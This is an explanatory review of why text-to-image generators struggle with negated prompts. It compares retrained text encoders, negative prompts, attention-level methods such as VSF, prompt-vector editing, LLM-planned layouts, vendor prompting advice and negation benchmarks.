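Park and colleagues made NegationCLIP by retraining CLIP's text encoder on about 229,000 captions that mention an absence. They produced these captions in two ways. In the first, a language model reads a caption such as "A man holding a cat near a white cake" and names something else that might be in the picture, such as candles. If a vision-language model finds no candles in the picture, the language model adds "with no candles" to the caption. The second method uses questions about pictures that have the answer "no". For example, if the answer to "Is the cat sleeping?" is "no", the same caption is changed to describe "a not-sleeping cat".

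Retraining worked better when the captions negated objects that could plausibly have appeared in the image. When Park and colleagues negated random objects instead, the retrained encoders did 1 to 6 points worse at choosing between "there is" and "there is no" captions, depending on the size of the model.

Park and colleagues left CLIP's image encoder unchanged, which kept the new text vectors close enough to the old ones to use in Stable Diffusion without retraining its image model. They generated five pictures for each of 107 negated prompts written by ChatGPT. A picture passed if the judge model mPLUG found the subject but not the negated thing. The pass rate rose from 29.5% to 44.9% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 30.8% to 42.1% in Stable Diffusion XL. On ordinary prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 did as well as before, but Stable Diffusion XL's score fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.802.

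*TNG-CLIP* describes a method that needs less computation because it writes the captions during training. For each picture, the program finds the most similar other picture in the batch, takes a noun from that picture's caption and adds it to the first picture's caption in a negated template, as in "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around." Each picture gets new negated captions every time it is used, and training takes only about 2.5% longer. The program checks that the noun is missing from the first picture's caption, but not from the picture itself, so some of the negated captions must be false.

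The same paper introduced Neg-TtoI, a set of 2,000 prompts such as "A woman is walking on the sidewalk without her dog." GPT-4o made the prompts by rewriting COCO captions so that something is absent. It then judged each picture by answering two positive questions, one about the thing that should be there and one about the thing that should not. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different text encoders.

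| Text encoder | Wanted thing present | Unwanted thing absent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 80.9% | 42.0% | 32.6% |
| TNG-CLIP | 75.8% | 63.1% | 45.7% |
| ConCLIP | 46.3% | 72.5% | 28.4% |
| Smaller CLIP with an adapter, no negation training | 45.7% | 67.3% | 28.3% |

The last row shows why the third column can be misleading. The smaller CLIP needed an adapter to produce vectors in the format that Stable Diffusion expects, and its pictures often lacked the wanted thing. They also lacked the unwanted thing more often than TNG-CLIP's did, even though the smaller CLIP had not been trained on negation, because a worse encoder leaves out more of everything.

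TNG-CLIP's gain of 13 points on both questions together is much better evidence, since its score for including the wanted things fell by only 5 points. But when the researchers gave the smaller CLIP the same training, its overall score rose from 28.3% to 41.7% almost entirely because the wanted thing appeared more often. The unwanted thing was absent 68.5% of the time, hardly more than before. Some of the benefit of this training may therefore have little to do with negation.

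### An independent test of the new encoder

Elfatairy and colleagues put NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran their whole benchmark. Accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, an increase within the chance variation of about 0.7 points.

This seems to contradict the 15-point gain that Park and colleagues found, but the tests differ in several ways. Most of their examples leave out an object or an action, which NegT2IBench doesn't test. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also fails about 64% of the NegT2IBench prompts with just one positive statement, so it is unlikely to improve on the longer ones. The "non-" in "a non-red cup" may also have been rare in NegationCLIP's training captions.

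The scoring differed too. Park and colleagues' figures depend on mPLUG, which agreed with people least of the eight judge models that Elfatairy and colleagues compared. Its kappa was 0.16 on questions about individual objects and statements, though it may do better on simpler questions, such as whether a man is wearing a hat.

The independent test also has a confound in the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Stable Diffusion ran at 9.0 with the original encoder and 7.5 with NegationCLIP. Elfatairy and colleagues call the comparison suggestive and don't treat it as a test of cause.

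Even without the confound, a small gain wouldn't rule out the encoder as a cause, because the image model wasn't trained on the new encoder's vectors. The success on objects is more informative because it shows that an unchanged image model can sometimes leave an object out when it receives better vectors.

### How a negative prompt works

Negative prompts use classifier-free guidance, which *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced to produce better pictures, though with less variety. During training, the program occasionally replaces the caption with an empty one, so a single model learns to draw both with and without a description. At each step of drawing, the model predicts the noise to remove twice, once for the prompt *p* and once for the empty prompt ∅, and the program combines the two predictions.

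guided prediction = *e*(∅) + *w* × [*e*(*p*) − *e*(∅)]

Here *e* is a prediction and *w* is the guidance scale. If *w* is 1, the result is the prediction for the prompt. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5 (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2023, *LLM-grounded Diffusion*), which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Let P(*x*) be the probability of a picture *x* in general, and P(*x* | *p*) its probability given the prompt. The probability that *p* is the right description of *x* is then proportional to P(*x* | *p*) / P(*x*). Guidance favours pictures that the prompt describes well by raising this ratio to the power *w*:

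P(*x*) × [P(*x* | *p*) / P(*x*)]^*w*

The logarithm of this is log P(*x*) + *w* × [log P(*x* | *p*) − log P(*x*)], which has the same form as the guidance formula because each noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the direction in which a picture's log probability changes fastest.

As Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, explain, users later found that they could put a description of what they didn't want in place of the empty prompt. With a negative prompt *n*, the formula becomes:

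guided prediction = *e*(*n*) + *w* × [*e*(*p*) − *e*(*n*)] = *w* × *e*(*p*) − (*w* − 1) × *e*(*n*)

With *w* at 7.5, the program adds 7.5 times the prediction for "a desk" and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for "lamp".

The following invented example reduces each prediction to two numbers, which measure how strongly it pushes the picture towards a desk and towards a lamp. The prediction for "a desk" also pushes the picture slightly towards a lamp because many pictures of desks include one.

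| | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0 | 0 |
| "a desk" | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "lamp" | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Guided, with the empty prompt | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Guided, with "lamp" as the negative prompt | 4.9 | −5.0 |

Ordinary guidance strengthens the lamp along with the desk. The negative prompt pushes the picture away from lamps, but also weakens the push towards the desk because lamps and desks often appear together.

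The encoder only has to represent "lamp", and the minus sign in the formula excludes it, so no part of the system has to interpret "not". Alshehri and colleagues similarly reversed CLIP's scores outside the model.

The same arithmetic applies to the confound in the encoder test, where the original encoder ran with a larger *w*. If that encoder represents "a non-red cup" much like "a red cup", the larger *w* would make the cup redder, which could have lowered the encoder's score on negated prompts. But the larger *w* may also have helped it draw the right objects, so it could have raised or lowered the score overall.

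Negative prompts also fail sometimes. According to Guo and Du's summary, Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt takes effect with a delay, mainly by cancelling unwanted content that has already started to form. Using it in the earliest steps could even add the unwanted content to the picture, and applying it later worked better.

### Negative prompts for fast generators

Many recent generators make an image in eight steps or fewer because their developers trained them to imitate a slower model. They usually compute one prediction per step, so there is no second prediction to subtract. Applying guidance to them anyway produces garish colours, and the image may blend the two prompts instead of leaving out what the negative prompt describes.

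Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip (VSF), moves the minus sign into the image model's attention. In attention, the model measures how well each patch of the unfinished picture matches each word of the prompt, then gives the patch a mixture of the words' content, with more from the better matches. VSF adds the words of the negative prompt and multiplies their content by a negative number, but leaves the matching unchanged. A patch that is starting to look like an umbrella therefore matches "umbrella" strongly and receives a strong push away from it, while a patch of wet pavement receives almost none.

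The strength of the push thus varies across the picture and from step to step. In Guo and Du's example of people in the rain, attention to the negative prompt was strongest above the people's heads, where umbrellas appeared when they switched VSF off. Reversing the whole representation of the negative prompt, including the part used for matching, had almost no effect.

NegGenBench, created to test VSF, contains 200 pairs of prompts written by a language model. Each pair has a main prompt and a negative prompt, which usually names an essential part of the main object, such as the wheels of a bike. A judge model checked whether each picture showed the main object and whether the excluded part was missing.

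| Method | Main object present | Excluded thing absent |
|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 99.0% | 19.5% |
| Ordinary guidance, slower 28-step generator | 100% | 30.0% |
| NASA, an earlier method for fast generators | 97.0% | 38.0% |
| VSF, set for picture quality | 98.0% | 42.0% |
| VSF, set for strong exclusion | 87.0% | 54.5% |

The first row is the kind of control that NegT2IBench lacks. About a fifth of its pictures left out the excluded thing, either by chance or because some of the main prompts contain hints such as "empty". People also checked 20 pictures per method, from ten selected prompts, and found the excluded thing absent in 55% of VSF's pictures and 15% of NASA's. The sample is small, but the two methods rank in the same order as in the table.

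Guo and Du also ran Qwen-Image on these pairs. It left out the excluded thing in 19% of pictures when they used a negative prompt and in 10% when they wrote the negation into the main prompt, which fits the idea that some of the failure comes from the wording. But most pictures still failed with the negative prompt, which has no "not" to interpret. VSF in its strong setting failed nearly half the time and sometimes left out the main object. For a request like a bike without wheels, the image model's own tendencies must be a large part of the problem.

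### Editing the prompt's vectors

Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of NegationCLIP, also blame such associations in *Negation without Confusion*. They argue that a generator fails on "a bakery without bread" because the vector for "bakery" already encodes some of the concept of bread. Their method, DeRO, changes the prompt's representation between the text encoder and the image model, without retraining either.

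First, a language model writes two sets of sentences for the prompt. For "a shoe without laces", the unwanted set includes "a sneaker with clearly tied shoelaces" and the wanted set includes "a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper". The text encoder turns these sentences into vectors. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds for each set the one direction that best summarizes it. The wanted direction is *s* and the unwanted one is *b*.

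DeRO processes the original prompt's vector in two ways and adds the results:

1. Keep only the part of the vector along *s*, then remove whatever lies along *b*.
2. Remove whatever lies along *b*, then keep only the part along *s*.

In an invented example, the first of two numbers stands for bread and the second for the rest of a bakery. The vector *b* is (1, 0), and *s* is (0.6, 0.8) because even descriptions of an empty bakery suggest some bread. The vector for "a bakery without bread" is (0.8, 0.6). The first way gives (0, 0.768) and the second gives (0.288, 0.384), which add up to a new vector of (0.288, 1.152). The number for bread was larger than the number for the rest of the bakery, and is now a quarter of its size.

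If we take these formulas literally, the new vector combines only *s* and *b*. Both directions come from the language model's sentences, so any detail of the user's prompt that those sentences miss would be lost. In effect, the language model supplies an alternative, such as a slip-on shoe, and DeRO steers the prompt towards it. GPT-4 occasionally wrote similar replacements for DALL·E 3, but as text rather than vectors.

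Park and colleagues tested DeRO on 480 negated prompts, using a judge model to score each picture from 0 to 1 on how well it matched its prompt.

| Generator | Unchanged | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.595 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.512 | 0.610 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.476 | 0.518 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.661 | 0.842 |

The gains depended on the negation word. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores for prompts with "without" rose from 0.166 to 0.458, while prompts with "nobody" already scored 0.950, presumably because scenes without people are common. On FLUX.1, NAG, another method that pushes attention away from a negative prompt, did almost as well as DeRO (0.826). But in a survey of 32 people, DeRO received a preference score of 0.536 for matching the prompt, against 0.347 for NAG and 0.115 for the unchanged generator.

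DeRO's score depends heavily on the language model's sentences. When Park and colleagues varied which language model wrote them, how they instructed it and how they selected the sentences, the score ranged from 0.503 to 0.711, a wider spread than the improvement in any row of the table. They acknowledge this sensitivity and leave relational and logical reasoning to future work.

### Letting a language model plan the picture

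In Lian and colleagues' system, a language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) turns the prompt into a plan with a captioned box for each object, a description of the background and a negative prompt. For "Two pandas in a forest without flowers", the plan has two boxes captioned "a panda", the background "A forest" and the negative prompt "flowers". Stable Diffusion then draws the objects one at a time, each in its box, and combines them into one picture.

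The image model normally doesn't receive the word "without". The language model has instructions to keep excluded objects out of the background description, and the system builds a new prompt from the plan because the original prompt could mislead the image model. Lian and colleagues give the example of "neither of the apples is red".

The negation test used 100 prompts of the form "A realistic photo of a scene without [object name]", and a detector checked whether the object appeared. The system got all 100 right, while Stable Diffusion alone got fewer than half. Replacing the system's own drawing method with any of four others left the score at 100%, so the success came from the plan and its negative prompt.

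This is good evidence that a language model from 2023 could reliably interpret a simple "without", but weak evidence about drawing, because the test is so easy. There were only ten objects, so the 100 prompts contain at most ten different sentences. Once the plan has moved "backpack" to the negative prompt, the remaining prompt is "a realistic scene", and such scenes rarely contain a backpack anyway. The system also couldn't lose points for leaving too much out, since the prompt doesn't specify anything in particular to include.

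### One child with shoes and one without

A prompt like "the girl has shoes and the boy has no shoes" is harder for all of these repairs because the image must show shoes on the girl but not on the boy. None of the studies reports results on such contrastive prompts, so the table gives predictions based on how each method works.

| Repair | What does the excluding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| NegationCLIP or TNG-CLIP | The retrained encoder's vectors | Uncertain, with a risk that both children are barefoot |
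| Negative prompt "shoes" | A minus sign applied to the whole picture | The girl may lose her shoes too |
| VSF with "shoes" | A minus sign wherever a patch resembles shoes | The girl may lose her shoes too |
| DeRO | Removal of one direction from the prompt | Weaker shoes on both children |
| Language model's plan | A separate caption for each child, or a negative prompt | Right with "a barefoot boy", wrong with "shoes" as the negative prompt |

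Of these repairs, only retraining the encoder keeps the prompt intact and tries to make the system interpret it better. But most of the training captions teach the encoder the wrong thing for this case. TNG-CLIP's captions negate only nouns that the rest of the caption doesn't mention, so the encoder learns that a thing after "no" should be missing from the entire picture. NegationCLIP's question-based captions are somewhat better because they can negate something about one particular animal or person.

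Park and colleagues show one encouraging example from a different task, in which a program had to outline the person a phrase described. The program did better with NegationCLIP on a phrase about someone in a red shirt "with no sunglasses in front of two women with sunglasses". However, this is a selected example, and outlining a person already in a picture is easier than drawing three people correctly.

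VSF acts more strongly on the parts of the picture that resemble the negative prompt. This doesn't make it well suited to contrastive prompts, because the girl's shoes resemble "shoes" as much as the boy's would. A user could try "a boy wearing shoes" as the negative prompt, but that might also remove the boy from the picture. DeRO has a similar problem, since a single direction for "shoes" doesn't encode whose shoes they are.

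Only the planning system gives each child a separate place. If the language model writes "a girl wearing shoes" for one box and "a barefoot boy" for the other, the image model no longer has to handle a negation, but it still has to keep the two descriptions apart. On Lian and colleagues' prompts for two objects in different colours, the basic system was right 65% of the time, and a version with GPT-4 and an image model trained to follow boxes reached 79%. The examples in their instructions also teach the language model to put whatever the user excludes into the negative prompt, which would be a mistake for this sentence.

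## Image products in everyday use

Most people who want a picture of a boy without shoes use a finished product such as ChatGPT or Midjourney. They can reword the prompt, but they can't retrain the product's text encoder or change the arithmetic inside its image model. Most makers of these products publish advice on wording prompts.

### The newest models

By December 2026, the newest image models included OpenAI's Images 2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and Midjourney V8.2. OpenAI reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with its products. Black Forest Labs introduced a small open-weight model in October, in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), and a faster commercial one on December 3, in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

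Earlier models from the same companies scored close to zero on T2I-NSI. Neither of the two large negation benchmarks of 2026 covers the new models, so it is unclear whether they handle "no" and "without" much better.

The rankings that companies cite don't establish whether a model handles negation well. Black Forest Labs points to third-party Elo rankings that place FLUX 3.1 Image above Nano Banana 2.1. Elo scores generally come from people choosing the better of two pictures, so a model can rank higher because of sharper detail and more natural light even if it draws objects the prompt excluded.

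Single demonstrations are easier to find. In Runware's *Nano Banana 2*, a guide to the Google model just before 2.1, a prompt for a photograph of the Trevi Fountain on a sunny afternoon produced a crowd. Adding "Negative prompt: people, crowds, tourists" to the end of the prompt removed it. The example is well chosen, because the fountain is normally full of tourists and the first prompt doesn't mention them. But it is one scene, picked by a company to illustrate a tip. The added text is also a labelled list that doesn't use "no" or "without", so the example shows that the model can follow an exclusion in the main prompt but doesn't test whether it can follow an ordinary negated sentence.

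### What the makers advise

Ideogram warns in *Handling Negatives* that the prompt "a man without a beard" may produce a man with a beard. It advises users to describe what they would see if the unwanted thing weren't there. Other companies give similar advice, with two exceptions.

| Maker | What to do about an unwanted thing | Example of the recommended wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | Describe the visible opposite | "a bald figure with smooth skin" |
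| Google (Nano Banana) | Describe the scene positively | "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic" |
| Black Forest Labs (FLUX 3 Image) | If a negative instruction fails, describe what fills the space | "an empty promenade" |
| Midjourney | List it after the `--no` parameter | "still life gouache painting --no fruit, apple, pear" |
| OpenAI (GPT-Image-2.6) | State the exclusion in the prompt | "No extra text, no watermarks, no unrelated logos" |

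Google's positive replacement for "no cars" still contains a negation, "no signs of traffic". Some sample prompts in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* also go against its own advice by ending in "No text" or containing "No other text". Bowers's *How do I write a good negative prompt?*, a help page for an advertising tool, recommends writing "No text or typography" directly in the prompt for Nano Banana Pro and similar models.

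OpenAI is the only one of the five that tells users to write exclusions in ordinary language without suggesting a positive substitute. However, the examples in its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* are less demanding than a boy without shoes. They mostly exclude extra text, logos, watermarks and heavy retouching, which many pictures would lack anyway. OpenAI also tells users to inspect the result. The advice is some evidence that OpenAI considers exclusions worth writing, but it is not a claim that they always work.

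Midjourney's `--no` parameter is a negative prompt. Midjourney's *No* lists "without any fruit" and "please don't add fruit!" as bad prompts, and describes `--no fruit` as equivalent to giving "fruit" a weight of −0.5. The exclusion can be partial. An older Midjourney page describes the result of `--no fruit` as a still life with "fewer fruits". The moderation system treats each word after `--no` separately, so someone who types `--no modern clothing` to get a historical costume may trigger a warning for requesting no clothing.

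Separate negative prompt fields are becoming less common. Google's older Imagen models had one, but Google scheduled those models for shutdown in August 2026 and recommends Nano Banana instead, which does not. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* states that FLUX.2 doesn't support negative prompts, and FLUX 3 Image has no field for them either. Users of these products have to put exclusions in the main prompt or find a workaround.

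### How much the advice proves

These guides are reasonable evidence that users run into the problem often enough for companies to write about it, but they don't show how often it happens. A product this widely used can fail rarely and still generate many complaints. Suppose one image in a thousand comes from a prompt that excludes something, and the product gets 95% of those right. At 4 billion images a week, that would still be 200,000 wrong pictures. People also tend to look for help only when a picture goes wrong.

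Guides can also stay in use after the models they were written for have been replaced. The fruit example on Midjourney's older page was still there when the page referred to V8.1. OpenAI's sentence about stating exclusions is identical in the *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* and the one for 2.6. Google's advice covers four models, including one it calls a legacy model, but not Nano Banana 2.1. None of this advice, whether to avoid "no" or to use it, is good evidence of how the latest version behaves.

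The explanations in the guides need the same caution. Ideogram says the problem arises because models learn to associate words with visual elements and don't understand absence. This fits some of the research on text encoders, but the page includes no experiment. Users who see only the prompt and the picture also can't tell whether the encoder, the image model or a prompt rewriter was at fault.

User reports are even weaker evidence, but they add something the guides leave out. Prompt FAQs, a guide by Midjourney users last edited in May 2026, recommends describing the visible scene first and using `--no` only if that isn't enough. It also points out that the unwanted thing may come from a word the user didn't suspect, such as a horn from "unicorn", a hat from "cowboy" or coffee cups from "café". Someone who wants a cowboy without a hat might do better to describe a rancher with windblown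 hair and not mention a hat.

### Negation in broad benchmarks

General benchmarks usually give little information about negation. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) compares itself with eight others, only one of which includes negation as a skill. Its 1,600 prompts come from professional designers, so they are closer to everyday use than prompts such as "a non-red cup". The related paper *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) defines the skill as specifying an absence or contradiction with "no", "not" or "without".

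Three people rated each picture from 1 (no match) to 5 (an exact match). DALL·E 3 had the highest average of the six image generators, with 4.3 on basic prompts and 3.4 on advanced ones. The advanced prompts also involve counting, comparing and telling similar objects apart, so the 3.4 isn't a negation score. When the 2024 results were broken down by skill, DALL·E 3 led on almost everything except negation. This is what one would expect if GPT-4's rewrites often kept the unwanted object in the text, as Conwell and colleagues found, but the benchmark didn't test that explanation.

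*GenAI-Bench* also found that generating three to nine pictures and using a judge model, VQAScore, to choose the best one raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. This may work less well for negated prompts, because VQAScore has to judge whether the picture matches the whole text, including the "without". It was one of the weaker judges in Elfatairy and colleagues' comparison. A person can avoid this problem by looking through the pictures and picking one without the unwanted object.

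A buyer who chooses an image generator by its overall score learns little about how well it handles negation. *UniGenBench++* (2025), which scores generators on many skills, places Janus-Pro near the bottom of a group of open generators whose overall scores run from about 71 to 82, and Z-Image-Turbo well above it. On Elfatairy and colleagues' single negated statements, Janus-Pro does better than Z-Image-Turbo, though part of its lead is probably accidental success.

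*Generative Image Models do NOT “Know” how to interpret “No”* (Kulkarni, 2025), a student poster from Arizona State University, tests six generators specifically on negation and reports failure rates of 67% to 84%. An image counted as a failure if VQAScore rated it a better match for the positive version of the prompt than for the negated one. If VQAScore gives too little weight to "no", it would mark some correct images as failures, so the true rates could be a good deal lower.

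### What a user can check

Some image products rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image, so this is the first thing to check. OpenAI lets developers see the revised prompt. Ideogram has a rewriter called Magic Prompt that users can turn on, and Ideogram says it often converts a negated sentence into a positive one. FLUX 3 Image has no field for switching on prompt expansion, but it could still rewrite prompts internally.

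If the revised text is available, users can check whether it names the unwanted thing. For a picture without shoes, "A barefoot boy running across a lawn" is more promising than "A boy with no shoes, his sneakers nowhere in sight," which names footwear twice. Looking at the picture is more reliable than asking the chatbot whether it contains shoes, since Nadeem and colleagues found that GPT-4 described an elephant with tusks as tuskless.

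Some newer products also plan before they draw, and a user can't always see the plan. Google's Gemini 3 image models produce interim "thought images" to refine the composition. GPT-Image-2.6 has a "complexity" setting, high by default, that controls how much it plans, but OpenAI doesn't support giving developers a summary of the reasoning. Planning could in principle catch a stray shoe before the final picture. A user can test this on the OpenAI model by running the same negated prompt at low and high complexity, with everything else unchanged.

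The next check uses three prompts to test whether naming what should appear instead works better. OpenAI's guide suggests the phrase "full body visible, feet included", which keeps the picture from being cropped at the boy's waist.

| Prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "A boy in a playground, full body visible, feet included" | How often the shoes are missing anyway |
| The same, with "He has no shoes" added | Whether the negation changes anything |
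| The same, with "He is barefoot" added | Whether the positive wording works better |

The first prompt is a control, which most of the benchmarks lack. Ten pictures per prompt are enough to find a large difference but not a small one. If two wordings both worked 60% of the time, their scores out of ten would differ by two or more about half the time, and by six or more about 1% of the time. So nine barefoot boys against three is worth acting on, but seven against five could easily be chance. The result may also change with the next version of the product.

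Test results from GPT-4's rewrites that named a different object and from the antonym prompts in T2I-NSI give some support to positive wording. But the positive version often asks for something slightly different. Ideogram suggests "a quiet pedestrian-only street" for a street with no cars, which is a different kind of street. Black Forest Labs' guide to FLUX 3 Image changes "a person without a hat" to a person with loose hair down to the shoulders, which doesn't work for a user who wants a bald man.

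Some absences also have no convenient name. A boy without shoes is "barefoot," but there is no such word for a clock without a minute hand. Kulkarni found that rewording the prompt was largely ineffective when part of an object had to be missing. For difficult cases, Black Forest Labs recommends describing the replacement early in the prompt, in more detail, and in a setting where it belongs.

Users can also work around the problem by letting the product draw the shoes and then asking it to remove them. Black Forest Labs describes removal in an edit as "an instruction, not a negation". The shoes are already in the picture, so the model has a specific object to find and take out. This may be the most practical method for "the girl has shoes and the boy has no shoes", because the user can limit the edit to one child. FLUX 3 Image accepts a box that confines the change to one area, and GPT-Image-2.6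 accepts a circle drawn around the object.

A model editing an image may change parts it wasn't asked to change. Gangwar reports that Nano Banana 2.1 is less likely to do this, and OpenAI advises pasting the approved edit back into the original if the rest of the picture has to stay identical.

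## Arguments about whether the models represent "not"

A generator that draws a barefoot boy for "a boy who has no shoes" may have applied "no" to "shoes", or it may have learned from captions that pictures described this way tend to show bare feet. One correct picture is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires testing the generator on other sentences.

### One operation for every statement

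In logic, "not" is an operator that turns any statement into one that is true exactly when the original is false. A system represents this operator if it applies the same operation to every statement, including ones that are new to it.

The idea rests on compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, point out that a language can follow this principle even if a particular speaker doesn't. They use the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a toy language whose ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorized 100 separate meanings, and both would use all the sentences correctly. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching them a new name in one sentence and checking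 whether they understand it with the other predicates, which only the speaker who knows the rule should be able to do.

Adding "not" makes memorizing sentences much less practical. A list of 100 sentences doubles to 200, and because "not" can also apply to a sentence that already contains it, no finite list can include every sentence.

To adapt Evans's test to image generators, a tester would teach a model a new object, such as an odd hat called a "dax", using only captions that describe the hat as present, and then ask for a boy with no dax. The table compares four ways a generator might treat "no".

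| What the generator does | "A boy with no shoes" | "It is not true that the boy has no shoes" | "A boy with no dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies one reversing operation | No shoes | Shoes | No dax |
| Ignores negation | Shoes | Shoes, by accident | Dax |
| Pushes away whatever a negation word accompanies | No shoes | No shoes, which is wrong | No dax |
| Has memorized "no shoes" as a phrase for bare feet | No shoes | No shoes, which is wrong | Dax |

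Only the reversing operation gets all three right. Double negation is a useful test only alongside single negation, because a generator that ignores both negations passes it. Leivada and colleagues cite research that found children aged three to five could interpret double negation.

The two large benchmarks provide little evidence on this. In NegT2IBench, the prompts with two negations negate two separate statements. T2I-NSI has nested prompts such as "no flowers are not vibrant", which Gautam and colleagues paraphrase as "all flowers are vibrant". If the positive prompt in such a pair also asks for vibrant flowers, a perfect generator would draw vibrant flowers for both prompts and get an index of zero, the same as a generator that ignored both negations.

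"Not above" allows a sharper prediction. A cup that is not above a plate can be below or beside it, so more pictures satisfy the negated statement than the positive one. A generator that can draw the positive relation and represents "not" should therefore score at least as well on the negated version, unless the remaining arrangements are unusually hard to draw. The same applies to "a non-red cup", which can be any of nine other colours. Nine of the eleven configurations that Elfatairy and colleagues tested scored lower on negated statements than on positive ones, and several scored close to what they would if they ignored the negation.

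This is good evidence that these generators don't apply "not" reliably, but it doesn't explain why. There are four main explanations. They are compatible, and some researchers hold more than one.

### The models lack sentence meaning

Leivada and colleagues argue that DALL·E 2's trouble with negation is part of a general failure to build the meaning of a sentence from its structure. When they asked for a dog chasing a man, or a man chasing a dog, the pictures contained both, but it was often unclear who was chasing whom. The prompt "The vase was broken by the woman" mostly produced a vase, without a woman or any breaking.

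Some researchers think a system needs more than text and pictures. It also needs a model of the world and a notion of true and false to map sentences onto. If they are right, "not" is a particular problem for a system without anything like truth, because the word has nothing to reverse.

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, make a similar argument about OpenAI's language model o3-mini-high. For example, the model had trouble writing deliberately ungrammatical sentences. They conclude that more computing power alone won't readily produce human-like composition. But the study hardly tests negation, though it includes "Not three students arrived", which the model rejected as odd without explaining why. The model is also several generations old, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

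The example of the dog and the man supports this explanation. Newer image generators are harder to explain this way, because they follow many positive sentences that depend on word order. FLUX.2-dev got 76.3% of NegT2IBench's single positive statements right. Four of the six equally sized categories relate one object to another, so even if FLUX.2-dev had been perfect on colour and material, it must have got at least 64% of the relations right. Placing objects at random would get about half of them right at most. So FLUX.2-dev seems to use some sentence structure, though this doesn't show that it has a general rule.

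Testing one generator on both reversed pairs, such as the dog and the man, and negated pairs of similar length would separate this explanation from the others. A generator that doesn't represent sentence meaning in general should fail on both. If it gets the reversals right and the negations wrong, the problem is narrower.

### Attention is unsuited to logic

In their survey, Vatsa and colleagues attribute much of the problem to attention, because it mixes the words of the prompt in continuous proportions, while an object is either in the picture or not. They don't expect larger models or small adjustments to solve this, and they recommend adding explicit symbolic mechanisms.

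They describe a generator as choosing the picture *x* with the highest total score for a prompt *y*:

score = Σ *αᵢ* × *fᵢ*(*x*, *y*) + *λ* × *R*(*x*)

Each *fᵢ* measures how well the picture meets one requirement, and *αᵢ* is the weight of that requirement. *R* measures how realistic the picture looks, and *λ* is its weight. A requirement is therefore only a preference, and realism can outweigh it.

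Suppose the prompt is "a desk without a lamp". In this invented example, the desk and realism each have a weight of 1, and the absence of a lamp has a weight of 0.3. A desk with a lamp is very typical, so it gets 0.9 for realism, while a bare desk gets 0.5. The picture with the lamp scores 1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the correct picture scores 1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8, so the generator draws the lamp.

If the lamp's absence had a weight of 0.5, the correct picture would have the highest score, 2.0. The formula allows training to produce that weight, so the example supports better training as much as it supports a new architecture.

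Their other arguments concern prompts that combine several requirements. They note that satisfying many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But that result describes the worst cases as the number of constraints grows, and "a desk without a lamp" has only one object to leave out.

They also argue that requirements interfere with each other. If a generator gets counting, position and negation right 70% of the time each, and the three are independent, it should get all three right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time. They measure interference by dividing the actual rate by this expected rate, so a ratio below 1 means the requirements are harder to meet together than they would be if independent. In their illustration, a ratio of 0.58 lowers the success rate to about 20%.

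Elfatairy and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether statements in a prompt interfere with each other. If they don't, the expected success rate for a prompt with two positive and two negated statements is the single positive score squared times the single negated score squared. Among the nine newer generators, the ratio of observed to expected rates runs from about 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to about 1.2 for Z-Image-Turbo, so some generators show strong interference and others none. The check is incomplete because each prompt stays within one category and doesn't combine negation with counting.

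The best support for this explanation is that accuracy falls quickly as prompts grow, to 8.4% at best with four statements. The strongest evidence against it comes from language models, which also use continuous attention. In Lian and colleagues' planning system, a language model correctly moved the excluded object to the negative prompt in all 100 test prompts, so attention can evidently support at least simple negation. Larger models may also handle negation better. FLUX.2-dev scores 13.6 points higher than the smaller FLUX.2-klein-9B on a single negated statement but only 3.5 points higher on a positive one, although the two differ in more than size.

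Researchers could test this explanation by training two image models on the same pictures and captions, one with ordinary attention and one with an added step that explicitly excludes things. If attention is the obstacle, the ordinary model should still do worse on negation no matter how many negated captions it is trained on.

### The models see too little negation

Vatsa and colleagues also blame the training data. Explicit negation is rare in COCO and LAION-400M, and by their figures it appears in only 1.63% of captions in CC3M, another web collection, and 2.5% in CC12M, its larger successor. On this view, a model with an ordinary architecture could learn "not" if it saw enough useful examples.

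The argument that training examples are too scarce is strongest for complex prompts. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that scenes with more than five objects of a kind make up less than 2% of samples, and arrangements with several spatial relations less than 5%. They put negation at about 0.6% of LAION-400M. If the three were independent, at most about 0.006 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 6 captions in a million would combine them all, or roughly 2,500 in that collection. But 0.6% of LAION-400M is still about 2.5 million captions with negation, so scarcity is a weaker explanation for failures on simple prompts such as "a desk without a lamp".

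Conwell and colleagues note that people learn relations, negation and numbers from orders of magnitude less data than these models are trained on. A defender could reply that a child hears "no" when it matters, such as when someone takes a toy away, while the negation in a web caption often has nothing to do with the picture. So only a small fraction of the counted examples may be useful.

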